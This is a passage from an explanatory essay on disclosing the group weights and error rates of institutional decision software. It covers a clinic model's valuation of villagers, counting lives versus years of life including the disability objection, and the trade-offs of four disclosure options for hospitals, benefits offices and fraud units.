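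Developers also object that competitors would copy their work. Cofone and Strandburg answer that trade secrecy benefits society only if copying would prevent innovators from recovering their investment. A public agency that builds its own tool doesn't need to recover its investment from customers. If it pays a company to build one to order, the fee already covers the development. The objection is more serious for a product sold to many customers, but even then a rival would learn little from a group weight. Knowing that the care-management software undercounted Black patients' illnesses would help a competitor build a better product rather than copy the existing one.

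Cofone and Strandburg suspect that institutions sometimes make both claims to hide shortcuts, and would therefore require them to justify secrecy. Institutions would first publish their error rates, since these reveal neither the code nor a way to cheat. If the rates differed between groups, or false alarms and missed cases were badly out of balance, the institution would have to explain why or disclose more.

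This test would flag some systems that weigh everyone equally, as in the earlier example of cancer treatment for men and women. That is a minor problem if the institution only has to explain the result. A bigger problem is that the test can miss unequal weights if the institution measures the wrong errors. The care-management software's error rates would have raised concern only if somebody had measured them against illness instead of spending.

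### How a single number can mislead

The headline "Clinic values villagers at 68%" would suggest that somebody at the clinic had decided this. It would also leave out the margin of error and the fact that a language model's weights can change with the task. A headline about PROGRESA could even have got the direction wrong, because the draft estimated a higher weight for indigenous households than for other households, while the published version estimated a lower one.

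Fazelpour points out that developers can often choose among several models that predict about equally well but differ substantially on measures of fairness. In an invented example, the clinic might have had three such models. Without knowing about the alternatives, readers may also assume that a published weight was necessary for accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy | Weight of a villager |
|---|---|---|
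| A, now in use | 81.2% | 0.68 |
| B | 81.1% | 0.85 |
| C | 80.9% | 0.97 |

If the clinic published only the 0.68, readers might assume a fairer model would make many more mistakes. The full table shows that it would make about three more per thousand patients. Publishing the alternatives also gives villagers something specific to ask for.

The usual remedy for a misleading number is to add the interval, the likely cause and the alternatives. This doesn't always work, because many people in the parole experiment misread even a simple chart of bias. But withholding the number can also mislead people. Patients who hear nothing will probably assume that the clinic treats everyone alike, which is further from the truth than a rough estimate of 0.68. For most readers, a short statement would be enough: "Our software passes over some villagers whom it would accept if they lived in town. We did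 not intend this, and we are correcting it."

### Equal lives or equal years

Publishing a weight does not settle whether it is right, and even people who agree that everyone should count equally can disagree about what to count. Suppose the heart clinic has one place left and two candidates. A place would reduce the older patient's chance of a fatal heart attack from 20% to 10%, and the younger patient's from 8% to 4%. If the programme prevented the attack, the older patient would live another 8 years and the younger patient another 40.

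| | Older patient | Younger patient |
|---|---|---|
| Reduction in the chance of death | 10 points | 4 points |
| Years gained if the programme prevents the death | 8 | 40 |
| Expected lives saved | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Expected years gained | 0.8 | 1.6 |

A clinic gives the place to the older patient if it counts lives equally and to the younger patient if it counts years equally. Each rule is unequal by the other's standard, because counting lives equally makes a year of the younger patient's life worth a fifth as much as a year of the older patient's, and counting years equally makes the older patient's life worth a fifth as much as the younger patient's. According to the specimen value label, the developer instructed the software "to count all patients equally". That would be true under either rule, so these two patients cannot tell from the label who will get the place.

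Supporters of counting lives say that each patient has only one life and as strong a claim to keep it as anyone else. Supporters of counting years reply that forty more years is a far greater benefit than one more month, and that a rule ignoring this difference wastes much of what medicine can do.

The most serious objection to counting years concerns disability. Suppose two 40-year-olds have the same heart risk, and a place would cut each one's chance of death by 5 percentage points. If saved, one would live another 40 years, while the other has a disability that shortens life and would live another 20. They have equal priority if we count lives, but if we count years, the expected gain is 2 years for the first patient and 1 year for the disabled patient, so the disabled patient's life counts half as much.

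Health economists often go further and adjust each year for its quality. If they scored a year with this disability at 0.7, the disabled patient's expected gain would fall to 0.7 years, about a third of the other patient's. The philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy in 1987, because suffering one misfortune lowers a person's priority for treatment. Critics add that the quality scores often come from people without the disability, who may underestimate how good life with it can be.

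A defender of counting years can answer that the rule does not single out disability, since it gives everyone with the same life expectancy the same priority. Ignoring life expectancy would also save fewer years of life overall. But the rule affects the disabled patient in the same way whatever its purpose.

Compromises tend to shift the disadvantage to somebody else. If the clinic counted at most five years of survival, as the UK's liver scheme does, the two 40-year-olds would tie again, which would protect the disabled patient. But in the earlier pair, the same cap would put the older patient first, by 0.5 years to 0.2, even though the younger patient stood to gain twice as many years in total. Disclosure would let patients see this trade-off and argue about it. *Accountability for reasonableness and criteria for admission, triage and discharge*, a review of ethical guidance for intensive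 care, explains that Daniels and Sabin's framework focuses on the process because agreement on principles is so hard to reach. A fair process would give the clinic a legitimate way to choose a rule, though the clinic might still choose a bad one.

### Four ways to disclose

An institution can publish everything, show it only to auditors, disclose it to people who ask, or publish the principle without the formula. Each option has some advantage in a hospital, a benefits office and a unit that looks for fraudulent claims.

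| | Hospital | Benefits office | Fraud unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | Patients and researchers can check the weights, and few people can fake a test result | Claimants can correct mistakes and claim what they are due | People can see how often the unit wrongly suspects their group |
| Auditors only | Protects the records of small groups and a vendor's code | Lets an expert check a purchased product | Keeps warning signs from people who would avoid them |
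| On request | A rejected patient can see how the rule applied | A refusal letter tells people that there is something to ask about | Someone the unit has cleared can learn why it was suspicious |
| Principle only | Easy to understand and debate | Explains who has priority without listing points to collect | May deter cheating without revealing how to avoid a check |

The case for publishing group weights, and the reasons for them, is strongest for hospitals. Patients can do little to change their age or how ill they are, and a mistake can be fatal. Disclosure on request is a poor substitute because patients the software passes over may not know there is anything to request. Publishing only a principle is not enough either, as patient groups' complaints about the UK's liver scheme show. The hospital can let auditors check the code and individual records instead of publishing them.

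A benefits office should also publish its group weights, along with the rules for who qualifies. It has a reason to withhold the exact points for details that people can easily change, such as nights in a shelter. Disclosure on request works better here than in a hospital, because applicants usually know when the office has refused them. The office could improve on this by putting the main reasons in the refusal letter, since people with little time or education may not ask for them.

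A fraud unit has the best case for keeping its formula secret. If it announced that it checks every claim above $5,000, dishonest claimants would ask for $4,900. Showing the formula to auditors can still restrain the unit. *Secret Reason-Giving* (2020), a law article about classified national security decisions, argues that having to give reasons, even in secret, modestly but usefully constrains officials. The auditors need the power to order changes or report to somebody who can, because claimants cannot object to a rule they have never seen.

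The unit can still publish much of what matters to honest people. Suppose 90% of the immigrants it investigates have done nothing wrong, compared with 60% of the other people it investigates. Publishing those figures would hardly help a cheat avoid investigation, but it would give immigrants good grounds to ask whether the unit uses a lower threshold for them. The share of fraud that the unit misses is more sensitive. If it catches only one cheat in fifty, announcing this could encourage more people to cheat, so the unit might give that figure only to its auditor.
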